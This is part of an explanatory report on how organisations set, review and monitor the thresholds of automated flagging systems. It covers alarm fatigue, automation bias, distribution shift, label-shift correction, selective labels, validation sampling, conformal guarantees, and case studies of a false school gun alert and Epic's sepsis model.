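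A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of the drug-safety alerts that prescribing software showed them. Many of these overrides were probably right, since a doctor may already know about a drug interaction and have allowed for it. An override rate therefore doesn't measure how many important alerts doctors missed. Jessica Ancker and colleagues found in 2017 that clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in the same visit. That study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders may differ from other patients.

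Frequent false alarms don't always make people ignore true ones. In 2009 Christopher Wickens and colleagues examined 495 warnings of possible collisions at American air traffic control centres, 45% of them false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but the study found no sign that they ignored true ones or responded to them more slowly. They had often redirected the aircraft before the warning came. The controllers were watching the same traffic as the software, so they could tell which warnings mattered.

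### Accepting a flag because a machine raised it

Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice from an AI system, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice, according to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Automation bias is the tendency that leads to over-reliance.

*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists. The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the size of the effect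 may not carry over to a real product.

The closest test of false flags is *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in a blood vessel, in brain scans of 20 patients, with and without AI findings. When the AI had marked something harmless, inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans unremarkable without seeing the mark and 23% after seeing it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced ones. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the results suggest that a skilled reader can reject a false flag if the image contains enough information to refute it.

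Wrong advice did less damage in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people who interpret X-rays. Participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their diagnosis. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points.

Some recent experiments found no such harm, or found the opposite error. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions that an AI model had answered with low confidence. Seeing the model's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, they adopted its wrong answers more often than not, but their accuracy didn't change significantly, presumably because many of them would have been wrong anyway.

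In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rating the factual accuracy of text under-relied on the AI whichever form of help it gave them. They also over-relied on it, but only when they saw its full output. Expertise can also make people too sceptical of AI. In three conditions of *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors were wrong more often than lay participants on questions where the AI's suggestion was correct.

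Measured over-reliance also depends on who decides the right answer. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 15.6% of judgements on 50 medical images counted as over-reliance under the original labels. The figure was 7.8% for the 27 images that were unambiguous under an independent standard. In every remaining error, the person missed disease that the AI had also missed. This result doesn't show that people reject false flags, because the AI raised none on those 27 images.

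### Which error prevails

Alarm fatigue leads reviewers to dismiss most flags, which lowers both the share of real cases they uphold and the share of false flags they uphold. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to the system, raises both shares. The same team could therefore look careless if its manager measures only the first share, or gullible if the manager measures only the second.

Fatigue and deference are both reasons to flag fewer cases. If fatigue halves the rates at which the previous section's imperfect reviewers act on true and false flags, to 40% and 1%, the right threshold rises from 3.0% to 4.8%. If the reviewers instead defer to the machine and the rates rise to 95% and 20%, the threshold rises to 10.8%. Deference is more harmful in this example because a wrongful action does a harm of 500. If the follow-up action were very mild, fatigue would be worse.

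How reviewers respond to flags depends largely on what they have learned about them. Dratsch's radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions, while a bank analyst sees false alerts every day. Low precision should therefore lead mainly to fatigue if reviewers quickly find out which flags were false, and to misplaced trust if they rarely do. It also matters whether reviewers can check the flags, as the air traffic controllers and the experienced aneurysm readers showed.

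Reviewers' incentives probably matter too. A reviewer who would be blamed for missing a gun, but not for calling the police unnecessarily, has good reason to confirm a doubtful flag. A busy doctor has a reason to dismiss an alert if accepting it means ordering more tests. None of the experiments above compared all these influences, so an organisation needs to measure which error its own reviewers make.

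### How extra flags can reduce the number of real cases caught

A lower threshold always flags at least as many real cases, but reviewers may recognise fewer of them. Suppose reviewers of the invented system recognise 90% of real cases in a very short queue, and this share falls by two percentage points for every 1,000 flags added.

| Threshold | Flags | Real cases flagged | Share recognised | Real cases caught |
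|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,095 | 600 | 88% | 527 |
| Middle | 5,850 | 900 | 78% | 705 |
| Low | 20,780 | 980 | 48% | 475 |

The low threshold flags 80 more real cases than the middle one, but reviewers catch 230 fewer. It is even worse than the high threshold, which gives reviewers about a twentieth as much work.

The rate of decline is invented, but the break-even point doesn't depend on it. Lowering the threshold from middle to low raises the number of real cases in the queue from 900 to 980, but this gain disappears if reviewers' sensitivity falls by more than about 8% of its previous value, for example from 78% to below 72%. In the luggage experiment, sensitivity fell by a quarter, from 80% to 60%, although the frequency of targets also changed more there. When the threshold drops from high to middle, sensitivity can fall by a third before the extra flags stop helping. Reviewer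 fatigue therefore most easily cancels the benefit of the last flags an organisation adds, because they contain so few real cases.

### Remedies

The simplest change is for the system to rank cases by how likely they are to be real, instead of sending every case above a fixed score, and for reviewers to work down the list until their time runs out. Reviewers then see the most likely cases before they tire. But *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that sorting examinations by expected cancer prevalence may subconsciously change how readily a radiologist calls one abnormal. A reviewer who knows that a case came from the bottom of the list may barely look at it. Shuffling each day's batch would hide the order, but the most likely cases would no longer come first.

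Seeding, which means putting known real cases into the queue so that reviewers see them more often, has had disappointing results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets, including slowing their responses and adding other targets that appeared more often. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known positives did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

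Seeding is still useful for measurement. If an organisation plants 100 known cases and its reviewers recognise 70, their sensitivity for cases of that kind is probably between 60% and 78%. Without planted cases, the organisation can hardly estimate sensitivity, because nobody looks again at the flags that reviewers dismiss.

A second reviewer can reduce either missed cases or wrongful confirmations, depending on the rule for combining the two opinions. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 80% of real cases and wrongly confirm 2% of harmless ones, and their mistakes are independent. If one confirmation is enough, together they recognise 96% of real cases and wrongly confirm about 4% of harmless ones. If both must confirm, they recognise 64% and wrongly confirm 0.04%. Requiring both makes sense when the follow-up action is harsh. In the earlier example, where a wrongful action does a harm of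 5,000, requiring both would lower the right threshold from 12.6% to about 3.4%, even with twice the review cost.

Real reviewers tend to find the same cases difficult, so a second reviewer will help less than if their errors were independent. The gain shrinks further if the second reviewer knows what the first decided. Wolfe tried having pairs work together on the same search, and this didn't improve detection. Hiding the machine's opinion until the reviewer has answered may help too, but only if the first answer counts. Participants in the X-ray study gave their own diagnosis first but still changed correct answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's feedback.

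The argument for limiting how many flags reviewers receive rests mostly on the arithmetic above. If mind wandering causes most misses, shorter sessions should help, but Dewis and colleagues measured attention and did not test a maximum workload. An organisation could start with a small queue that includes some known cases and enlarge it only while the number of real cases caught keeps rising.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

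On 20 October 2025, police with guns drawn handcuffed four teenagers outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after a false alert that reviewers had already cancelled. The county's schools use Omnilert software to search security-camera images for guns. The software had flagged a bag of crisps held by a 16-year-old who was waiting for a ride home after football practice.

Omnilert's own staff check the software's flags before the schools see them. The state's inspector general for education found that these checks removed 96% of flagged objects (Matthews, 2026, *What is Omnilalert?*). The software therefore raised about 25 flags for each alert that reached the schools. Fewer than 1% of the alerts the schools received over two years required a call to the police. The students' lawsuit describes more than 99% of alerts as false positives, but Matthews points out that the inspector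 general didn't quite find this, because some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the official timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. Two school safety officials and a police representative examined and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours. The first patrol officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

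The Banner, citing the inspector general's findings, reports that fifteen people had received the alert. The principal opened it from a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. Enlarging the image on a phone could hide the cancellation notice, which the principal noticed only after talking to the police. Under the district's rules, the safety office decides whether to call the police and principals receive alerts only for their information, but the system didn't prevent principals from acting on them.

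The reviewers made the right decision within two minutes, so this case would have counted as a success in a study of their accuracy. In the threshold formula, f has to cover every route from a flag to the follow-up action, including a phone call by someone outside the review.

The inspector general recommended reconsidering how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training staff twice a year. Sending alerts to principals only after the safety office had confirmed them would have kept this false alarm from reaching a principal, but it would also delay a warning about a real gun.

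The four students sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled. Omnilert apologised for the students' experience in a statement to WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips*). The company said its system sends reviewers anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst outcome, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Its tolerance for false positives is defensible if cancellations are final. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit alleging that its system missed a gun before a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025.

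Review can also fail at the earlier stage. Jacobs, in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*, describes a false alert from another company, ZeroEyes, whose analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before alerting a school. Stricter rules about cancelled alerts would not have prevented this lockdown, but a second independent reviewer might have.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

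The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in policing and welfare. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the only cognitive bias the Act names. The article sets no limit on the number of flags per reviewer and no specific rule on alarm fatigue, though its general requirement of effective oversight could cover both.

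These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, such as deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

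Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on a camera with a watchlist. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Requiring both to agree protects harmless people better than other forms of second review, but it misses more real matches. The rule doesn't apply where EU or national law considers it disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, the areas where acting on a false match can do the most harm.

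## What happens when the population changes

Developers measure a system's errors on one set of cases, and an organisation then uses the system on another. The new cases may come from a different hospital or country, or from the same place a year later. Any difference between the two populations is a distribution shift, and it can make a threshold that was well chosen for the first population wrong for the second.

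A model's performance can fall sharply when the population changes. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to detect early cancerous changes in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The training images came from two Dutch hospitals, and the organisers' own images from 12 centres. One team's model had an average AUROC of 0.95 on training images the team had held back. On separate images its AUROC fell to 0.77, and its precision was 1.1% at a sensitivity of 90%. If there is one cancer for every 100 harmless images, as the contest assumed, the model would flag about 80% of the harmless ones at that sensitivity.

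The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a different base rate alone can't explain the fall. The team attributed the fall to differences in imaging conditions between centres.

### Three kinds of shift

In label shift, the base rate changes, but real and harmless cases each look the same as before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a model trained to recognise pneumonia from X-rays when 0.1% of patients have it. The following January, the same model marks 5% of patients as having pneumonia. If the disease looks the same on an X-ray in both periods, the model's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Its precision has risen with the base rate, but its predicted probabilities are now too low, because it learned them when pneumonia was rare.

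In covariate shift, the mix of cases changes, but the chance that a case with given features is real stays the same. Suppose a clinic's patients fall into three groups, the model gives each group the right probability, and the clinic flags everyone at 10% or above. The clinic then starts receiving many more moderate-risk patients.

| Chance of being a real case | Flagged? | Patients before | Real cases before | Patients after | Real cases after |
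|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | No | 95,000 | 190 | 80,000 | 160 |
| 5% | No | 4,000 | 200 | 19,000 | 950 |
| 40% | Yes | 1,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Total | | 100,000 | 790 | 100,000 | 1,510 |

The system still flags 1,000 patients, 40% of them are still real cases, and its scores are still calibrated. A manager who watches only the flags would see nothing unusual, but sensitivity has fallen from 51% to 26%. The base rate has also nearly doubled, so a changed base rate doesn't prove that the shift is a label shift.

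In concept shift, the link between features and outcome changes. For example, criminals might start to move money through a type of payment that used to be harmless, while the payments look the same as before. *Survival analysis under label shift* (2025) defines concept shift strictly, requiring the mix of features to stay the same. Under that definition, the number of flags can't change, because the software calculates its scores from the features alone. Every measure that depends on which cases are real can therefore get worse while the workload stays the same.

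| | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | What real and harmless cases look like | The chance that a case with given features is real | The mix of features |
| Sensitivity and specificity | Unchanged | Can change | Can change |
| Precision | Rises or falls with the base rate | Can change | Can change |
| Calibration | Lost | Kept, if the model was right about each kind of case | Lost |
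| Number of flags | Changes, but only slightly when cases are rare | Can change a lot | Unchanged |

A model's calibration may not hold under covariate shift. For example, a software update on a mammography machine can produce images unlike any the model learned from, and the model's probabilities may be wrong for those images.

Lipton and colleagues point out that label shift is a reasonable assumption when the condition causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. Covariate shift fits better when the features cause the outcome. If something unrecorded affects both, neither assumption holds exactly. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies combinations of the two shifts and notes that critics find either one alone too simple for many tasks. Real changes often combine both, which is one reason the same sepsis alert can perform differently at different American hospitals.

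### Correcting scores for a new base rate

Label shift is the easiest kind to correct. The correction works on odds instead of probabilities:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds ÷ old base-rate odds)

Suppose a model trained on data with a base rate of 10% gives a case a score of 30%, but the base rate is now 1%. The base-rate odds have fallen from 1:9 to 1:99, so they are 11 times smaller. A score of 30% means odds of 3:7, or about 0.43. Dividing by 11 gives 0.039, which is a probability of 3.75%.

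If the scores are left uncorrected, the threshold will be far too low. In the earlier example with imperfect reviewers, flagging a case was worthwhile if its probability of being real was above 3%. A case that scores 3% on the old scale now has a true probability of only 0.28%, so the organisation would be accepting about 356 false positives, rather than 32, for one more real case. It should either correct the scores or raise the threshold on the old scale to about 25%. Both changes flag the same cases. The correction keeps the cases in the same order, so it doesn't help the system tell real cases from harmless ones.

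Many systems need this correction as soon as they are deployed, because developers often train them on data with an artificially high share of real cases. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives the example of a medical study that deliberately recruits as many ill people as healthy ones. If 1% of patients are ill in practice, a patient who gets a score of 90% from a model trained on that study has about an 8% probability of being ill.

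*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that thresholds tuned by trial and error may also be unsuitable after the base rate changes, and recommends recalibrating the model when that happens. It found that accuracy and F1, which both depend on the base rate, were among the most common measures in studies that compare medical image software.

### Estimating the new base rate without labels

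The correction needs the new base rate, which an organisation rarely knows. It can estimate the rate without reviewing any new cases if it trusts the sensitivity and false-positive rate it measured before. The share of cases that the system flags is a mixture of the two, so

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

The invented system has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, so at a base rate of 1% it flags 5.85% of people. If it starts to flag 9.25%, the new base rate is (9.25 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 5%. This method is old and also works with more than two categories. Lipton and colleagues proved that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow, even if the software's probabilities are inaccurate. Their proof requires that the shift is a label shift, that the old data include every category, and that the software's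 output differs between categories.

When cases are rare, the estimated base rate is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate. If the true base rate is 1% and the true false-positive rate is 5%, an organisation that assumes a false-positive rate of 4% would estimate the base rate at 2.2%. If it assumes 6%, the estimate would be slightly below zero.

Saerens and colleagues proposed a second method, which uses the scores themselves. It starts from the old base rate and proceeds in a loop:

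1. Correct every new score for the current estimate of the base rate.
2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.
3. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

Saerens and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, using a neural network trained on equal numbers of two classes. When the true share of one class was 10%, their average estimate was 14.7%, compared with 18.1% from the flag-counting method. Correcting the scores with the 14.7% estimate raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true base rate. An estimate that is about 50% too high can therefore still be useful, though most flagging systems look for things much rarer than 10%.

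Later work has improved the loop by calibrating the scores first. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) notes that this combination had performed best in earlier comparisons, and reports better results with a new method. The tests used handwritten digits and small photographs, so they don't show how well the new method would estimate the frequency of a rare crime or disease.

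All these methods can fail badly under a different kind of shift. In the clinic example, the true base rate rose from 0.8% to 1.5%. Counting flags would suggest no change, because the clinic still flags 1,000 patients. The loop would settle on an estimate of about 14%. Scores of 5% used to be nearly seven times as common among real cases as among harmless ones, so the many new patients with that score would push the estimate up. The loop would then raise scores that were already right. Under strict concept shift, both methods would give the old base rate even if the real one had changed.

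### Telling the shifts apart

An organisation should therefore find out which kind of shift it has before correcting anything. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that a base-rate correction can drastically worsen calibration when the cause is covariate shift. Their method, which needs no labels for the new images, compares the scores and general appearance of the old and new images. If either differs, it estimates the new base rate and resamples the old images to match. If the two sets then look alike, the base rate explains the difference. If they still look different, covariate shift is present, and a further comparison of the scores shows whether the base rate has also changed.

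Both comparisons are necessary. Using only the scores, the researchers detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among patients with chest X-rays. Using only the images' appearance, they detected fewer than half of the changes in base rate. Using both, they correctly identified, on average, 85% of changes in base rate from 500 images and 95% from 1,000.

Roschewitz and colleagues created the shifts by resampling existing datasets, so a real shift may be harder to classify. Rare conditions would also need far more images, because at a base rate of 0.1%, a set of 500 has only about a 40% chance of containing at least one real case.

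Another way to detect a shift is to train a second model to distinguish old cases from new ones. According to the review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), an AUROC near 0.5 means the second model can't tell them apart, while a high value means the populations differ. But a high value doesn't mean the system has become worse. If a hospital starts printing a new logo in the corner of its X-rays, the second model could separate old from new perfectly even if the logo had no effect on diagnosis. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises existing detectors for raising false alarms about such harmless shifts.

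Methods that look only at features can't detect a pure concept shift, because the features haven't changed. To find one, an organisation has to learn which cases were real, and two problems make that difficult.

### Missing outcomes and feedback

An organisation usually learns the truth only about cases that somebody examined, which researchers call the selective-labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in custody would have come back for trial. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives one from child welfare, where agencies see some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, only for the reports they chose to investigate.

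A flagging system's sensitivity looks better than it is when most of the cases it misses are never discovered. Suppose a system finds 900 real cases and misses 100. If ten of the missed cases later come to light by chance, the records contain 910 real cases, and the system's apparent sensitivity is 900 out of 910, or about 99%. Its true sensitivity is 90%.

Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to the kinds of case it under-represents. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the data include everything the decision-maker knew. If reviewers never open cases that score below the threshold, the sample contains none to give more weight to. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using experts' decisions to fill in missing outcomes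 where the experts consistently agree, which helps only if experts who agree are usually right.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers. If cases are assigned at random, a strict official may investigate a case that a lenient one would have dismissed, and the outcome shows whether dismissing it would have been a mistake. This could help measure errors among flagged cases, but not among cases the software never flags.

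*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which incomplete records are enough to calculate an algorithm's performance exactly. The choice of which cases to examine must depend only on recorded information, and every kind of case must have some chance of being examined. Otherwise, the records may give only a range of possible values. A random sample of unflagged cases meets both conditions by design, so it is more useful than a much larger archive of reviewed flags.

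The second problem is feedback, because acting on a flag can change the outcome that the organisation later records. Suppose doctors treat the 900 real cases flagged by the invented system, and early treatment prevents the disease in half of them. The records then show 450 true positives among 5,850 flags, so successful treatment makes precision appear to fall from 15% to 8%. A model retrained on those records would underestimate how often early signs lead to the disease without treatment.

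Feedback can also exaggerate a pattern. Suppose two districts have the same rate of benefit fraud, but a system sends 80% of investigations to one of them. That district will account for about 80% of the recorded fraud, and a model that learns from the records will treat living there as a warning sign. It may then send even more investigators there.

### Validating a system before using it

An organisation can avoid most of these problems through local validation, which means measuring errors on the population and in the setting where the system will be used, if it does this in the right order.

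1. The organisation writes down what counts as a real case and then runs a silent trial, in which the software scores live cases but nobody sees the flags. Staff work as usual, so the flags can't influence the outcomes. The trial also shows how many flags to expect on a busy day.
2. Reviewers examine a sample of the flagged cases and a random sample of the unflagged ones. To avoid automation bias, they shouldn't know which is which.
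3. Analysts calculate the errors separately for groups such as men and women, or patients at different sites. Removing a bias on old data doesn't guarantee fair results on live cases, as Amsterdam found when it piloted a system for welfare applications.
4. The organisation resets the threshold on its own data. It sorts the reviewed cases by score, finds the share of real ones in each band and places the threshold where that share reaches the minimum justified by the costs. It then checks the result on cases that it did not use to choose the threshold.
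5. Staff start to see the flags, and the organisation keeps measuring errors under a rule for when to stop.

The fourth step needs many cases close to the threshold. To measure a share of 3% to within one percentage point, reviewers have to examine about 1,100 such cases. A silent trial can't measure how reviewers will behave once they see real flags all day, so the organisation still has to plant known cases in the queue after launch.

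During a silent trial in a high-risk setting, the software may flag a patient who needs help and nobody will act on it. Staff would have missed that patient without the software too, but the organisation now has a record of the warning. A short trial, or one on recent past cases whose outcomes are already known, limits this risk. Past cases are a less reliable test if the population has changed since.

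### How many cases reviewers must check

Measuring sensitivity takes a large random sample when real cases are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, the sample needs about 100,000 cases to contain 100 real ones. If the system flagged 80 of those 100, its sensitivity is probably 80%, give or take 8 percentage points, since 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100) is about 0.08. At five minutes a review, 100,000 reviews take more than 8,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many reviews. Measuring sensitivity separately for five groups, each with the original margin, would take five times as many if the groups were equally large and had the same base rate.

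Score-stratified sampling reduces the work. Reviewers examine a larger share of the high-scoring cases, where real cases are more common, and analysts weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

| Score | Cases | Real cases | Share reviewed | Reviews | Real cases expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20,000 | 800 | 1 in 10 | 2,000 | 80 |
| Just below the threshold | 80,000 | 190 | 1 in 5 | 16,000 | 38 |
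| Low | 900,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 | 9,000 | 0.1 |

Each real case in the sample represents 10, 5 or 100 cases in the population, depending on its row. With 27,000 reviews, the standard formula gives a margin of error of about 7 points, slightly smaller than the random sample's margin with 100,000 reviews.

However, the saving depends on low scores containing very few real cases, which is hard to confirm from the sample. Most samples of 9,000 low-scoring cases would contain no real case. Even then, at 95% confidence, there could be up to about 300 real cases among the 900,000. If there were 300, sensitivity would be about 62% instead of 80%. One real case in the sample would represent 100 among the 900,000 and lower the estimated sensitivity to about 73%. An organisation that suspects its software misses some kind of case should review more of the low scores, or look for missed cases in other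 records such as complaints and hospital admissions.

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) also recommends stratified sampling by demographic and clinical group to estimate a changed base rate with fewer labels. It notes that a changed base rate takes fewer labels to detect than a concept shift, because the analyst needs to know only how many cases are real, not how their features relate to the outcome.

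### Monitoring and a rule for stopping

A system's errors can change after launch, so the organisation has to keep checking them. The number of flags and the average score take almost no effort to monitor and can reveal a new scanner or a sudden outbreak. Checking a small random sample of unflagged cases each month, and reviewers' findings on the flags just above the threshold, can reveal changes that don't appear in the scores.

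The organisation should set a stopping rule in advance that specifies which result would make it act and who decides. For instance, it might go back to a silent trial if fewer than 3% of the flags just above the threshold turn out to be real. Without such a rule, managers who have already paid for the system can explain away each bad month.

Frequent checks for changes in the population create false positives. A statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeated weekly on independent data, has a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year even if nothing has changed. Sequential tests solve this by limiting false alarms over the whole monitoring period. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies one to the system's errors, so that it raises an alarm when performance drops too far and not whenever the data change.

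Some of these tests work like a gambler who starts with €1 and bets at fair odds that new cases differ from old ones. If they don't differ, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches €20 is at most 5%, so setting the alarm at €20 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, however often the analyst looks. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) adapts the idea to text and other unstructured data, and controls the average time until a false alarm. The method continually updates its estimate of what has changed. At the same false-alarm level, it detected shifts faster than methods with a fixed estimate on three real datasets, including one from software that writes clinical notes. Its control of false alarms is approximate and improves as the sample of old cases grows.

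### What conformal guarantees promise

Some developers offer a mathematical guarantee in place of a measured error rate. The most common kind comes from conformal prediction, which turns a model's scores into a set of plausible answers. Suppose the developer wants the set to contain the true answer at least 90% of the time. The developer takes a group of labelled cases, records the probability the model gave to the correct answer in each, and finds a cutoff that about 90% of those probabilities meet or exceed. For a new case, the software keeps every answer whose probability is at or above the cutoff. If it keeps both "real" and "harmless", or neither, a person reviews the case.

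The ordinary guarantee holds with any model, even a poor one, because a poor model sends more cases to reviewers. But the guarantee is an average over all cases, so software can meet it while missing almost every rare one. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, failing truck parts made up 1.7% of one dataset, and under some models the ordinary guarantee covered fewer than 1% of them. Across all 15 datasets, it covered an average of 30.5% of the rare cases.

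A developer can instead calculate separate cutoffs for real cases and harmless ones. That raised the average coverage of rare cases to 92.2%, but it increased the share of cases needing review from 12.5% to 38.3%. Separate cutoffs also require enough real cases. With 100 real cases to set the cutoff, a 90% target would usually produce true coverage between about 84% and 95%.

Both the ordinary and per-class guarantees assume that new cases are similar enough to the labelled ones that the order of the cases carries no information. Under pure label shift, where only the classes' frequencies change, the per-class guarantee still holds because cases within each class look the same as before. The ordinary guarantee may not hold unless the developer adjusts for the new base rate. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) tested such adjustments on simulated data with five classes. When only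 the class frequencies changed, the methods reached their 90% coverage target. When the features' variance also increased by 20%, coverage fell below 90% at every sample size, even when the methods used the correct frequencies.

A strict guarantee can require a very large number of flags. In *SCOUT*, Tommasino and Rinaldi (2026) built software that finds tissue in scanned microscope slides and flags slides where it may have made a mistake. They grouped related slides, usually by patient, and limited the share of all groups that could contain an unreviewed mistake. A limit of 10% meant flagging 31.4% of the test slides, which caught 61.9% of the groups with mistakes. A limit of 5% meant flagging 71.2% of the slides, about 61 more, and caught 95.2% of the groups with mistakes, seven more. Neither limit takes into account the effort of a review or the harm from a mistake.

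Tommasino and Rinaldi's guarantee also holds only on average across the mix of sources in their data. When they left one source at a time out of training, the share of groups with a mistake ranged from none at one source to 67% at another. A laboratory whose slides resemble those of the worst source could far exceed the limit on unreviewed mistakes, and would need to reset the cutoff using its own slides.

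## Sepsis alerts in American hospitals

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's own response to an infection. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 11 million sepsis-related deaths worldwide in 2017. Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and fluids, and studies link each hour of delay in giving antibiotics to a 4% to 7% higher risk of death in adults. Early sepsis is easy to miss because fever, a fast pulse and confusion have many other causes.

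Hospitals have reason to tolerate many false sepsis alerts, because a missed case can kill the patient and a false alert usually takes a few minutes of a nurse's or doctor's time. How many they should tolerate also depends on how many real cases the alerts find before the staff do, and on what happens to patients who didn't need treatment.

The best-known American system is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many hospitals use. Every 15 minutes, the model scores each adult patient from 0 to 100, based on information such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medication. When the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital, the system alerts staff to possible sepsis. The score isn't a probability, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

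### Version 1

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. An independent test published in 2021 covered 38,455 hospital stays. According to Azamfirei and colleagues, the model found 33% of sepsis cases and its precision was 12%, which means it raised about seven false flags for each true one.

Many of the model's correct alerts also came too late to help. It used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports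 a median warning time of zero minutes at two emergency departments in Houston. In half of the visits with both an alert and sepsis, the alert came after the sepsis had begun.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients before they switch it on. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organisations still had version 1.

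### Version 2 at four health systems

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 visits to four health systems, including emergency visits that didn't lead to admission. To compare the sites fairly, they found the cutoff score that would flag 60% of sepsis cases at each one. The sepsis rates in the table leave out some early cases.

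| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of hospital | Tertiary | Tertiary | Academic and community | Safety-net |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score giving 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per correct alert, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

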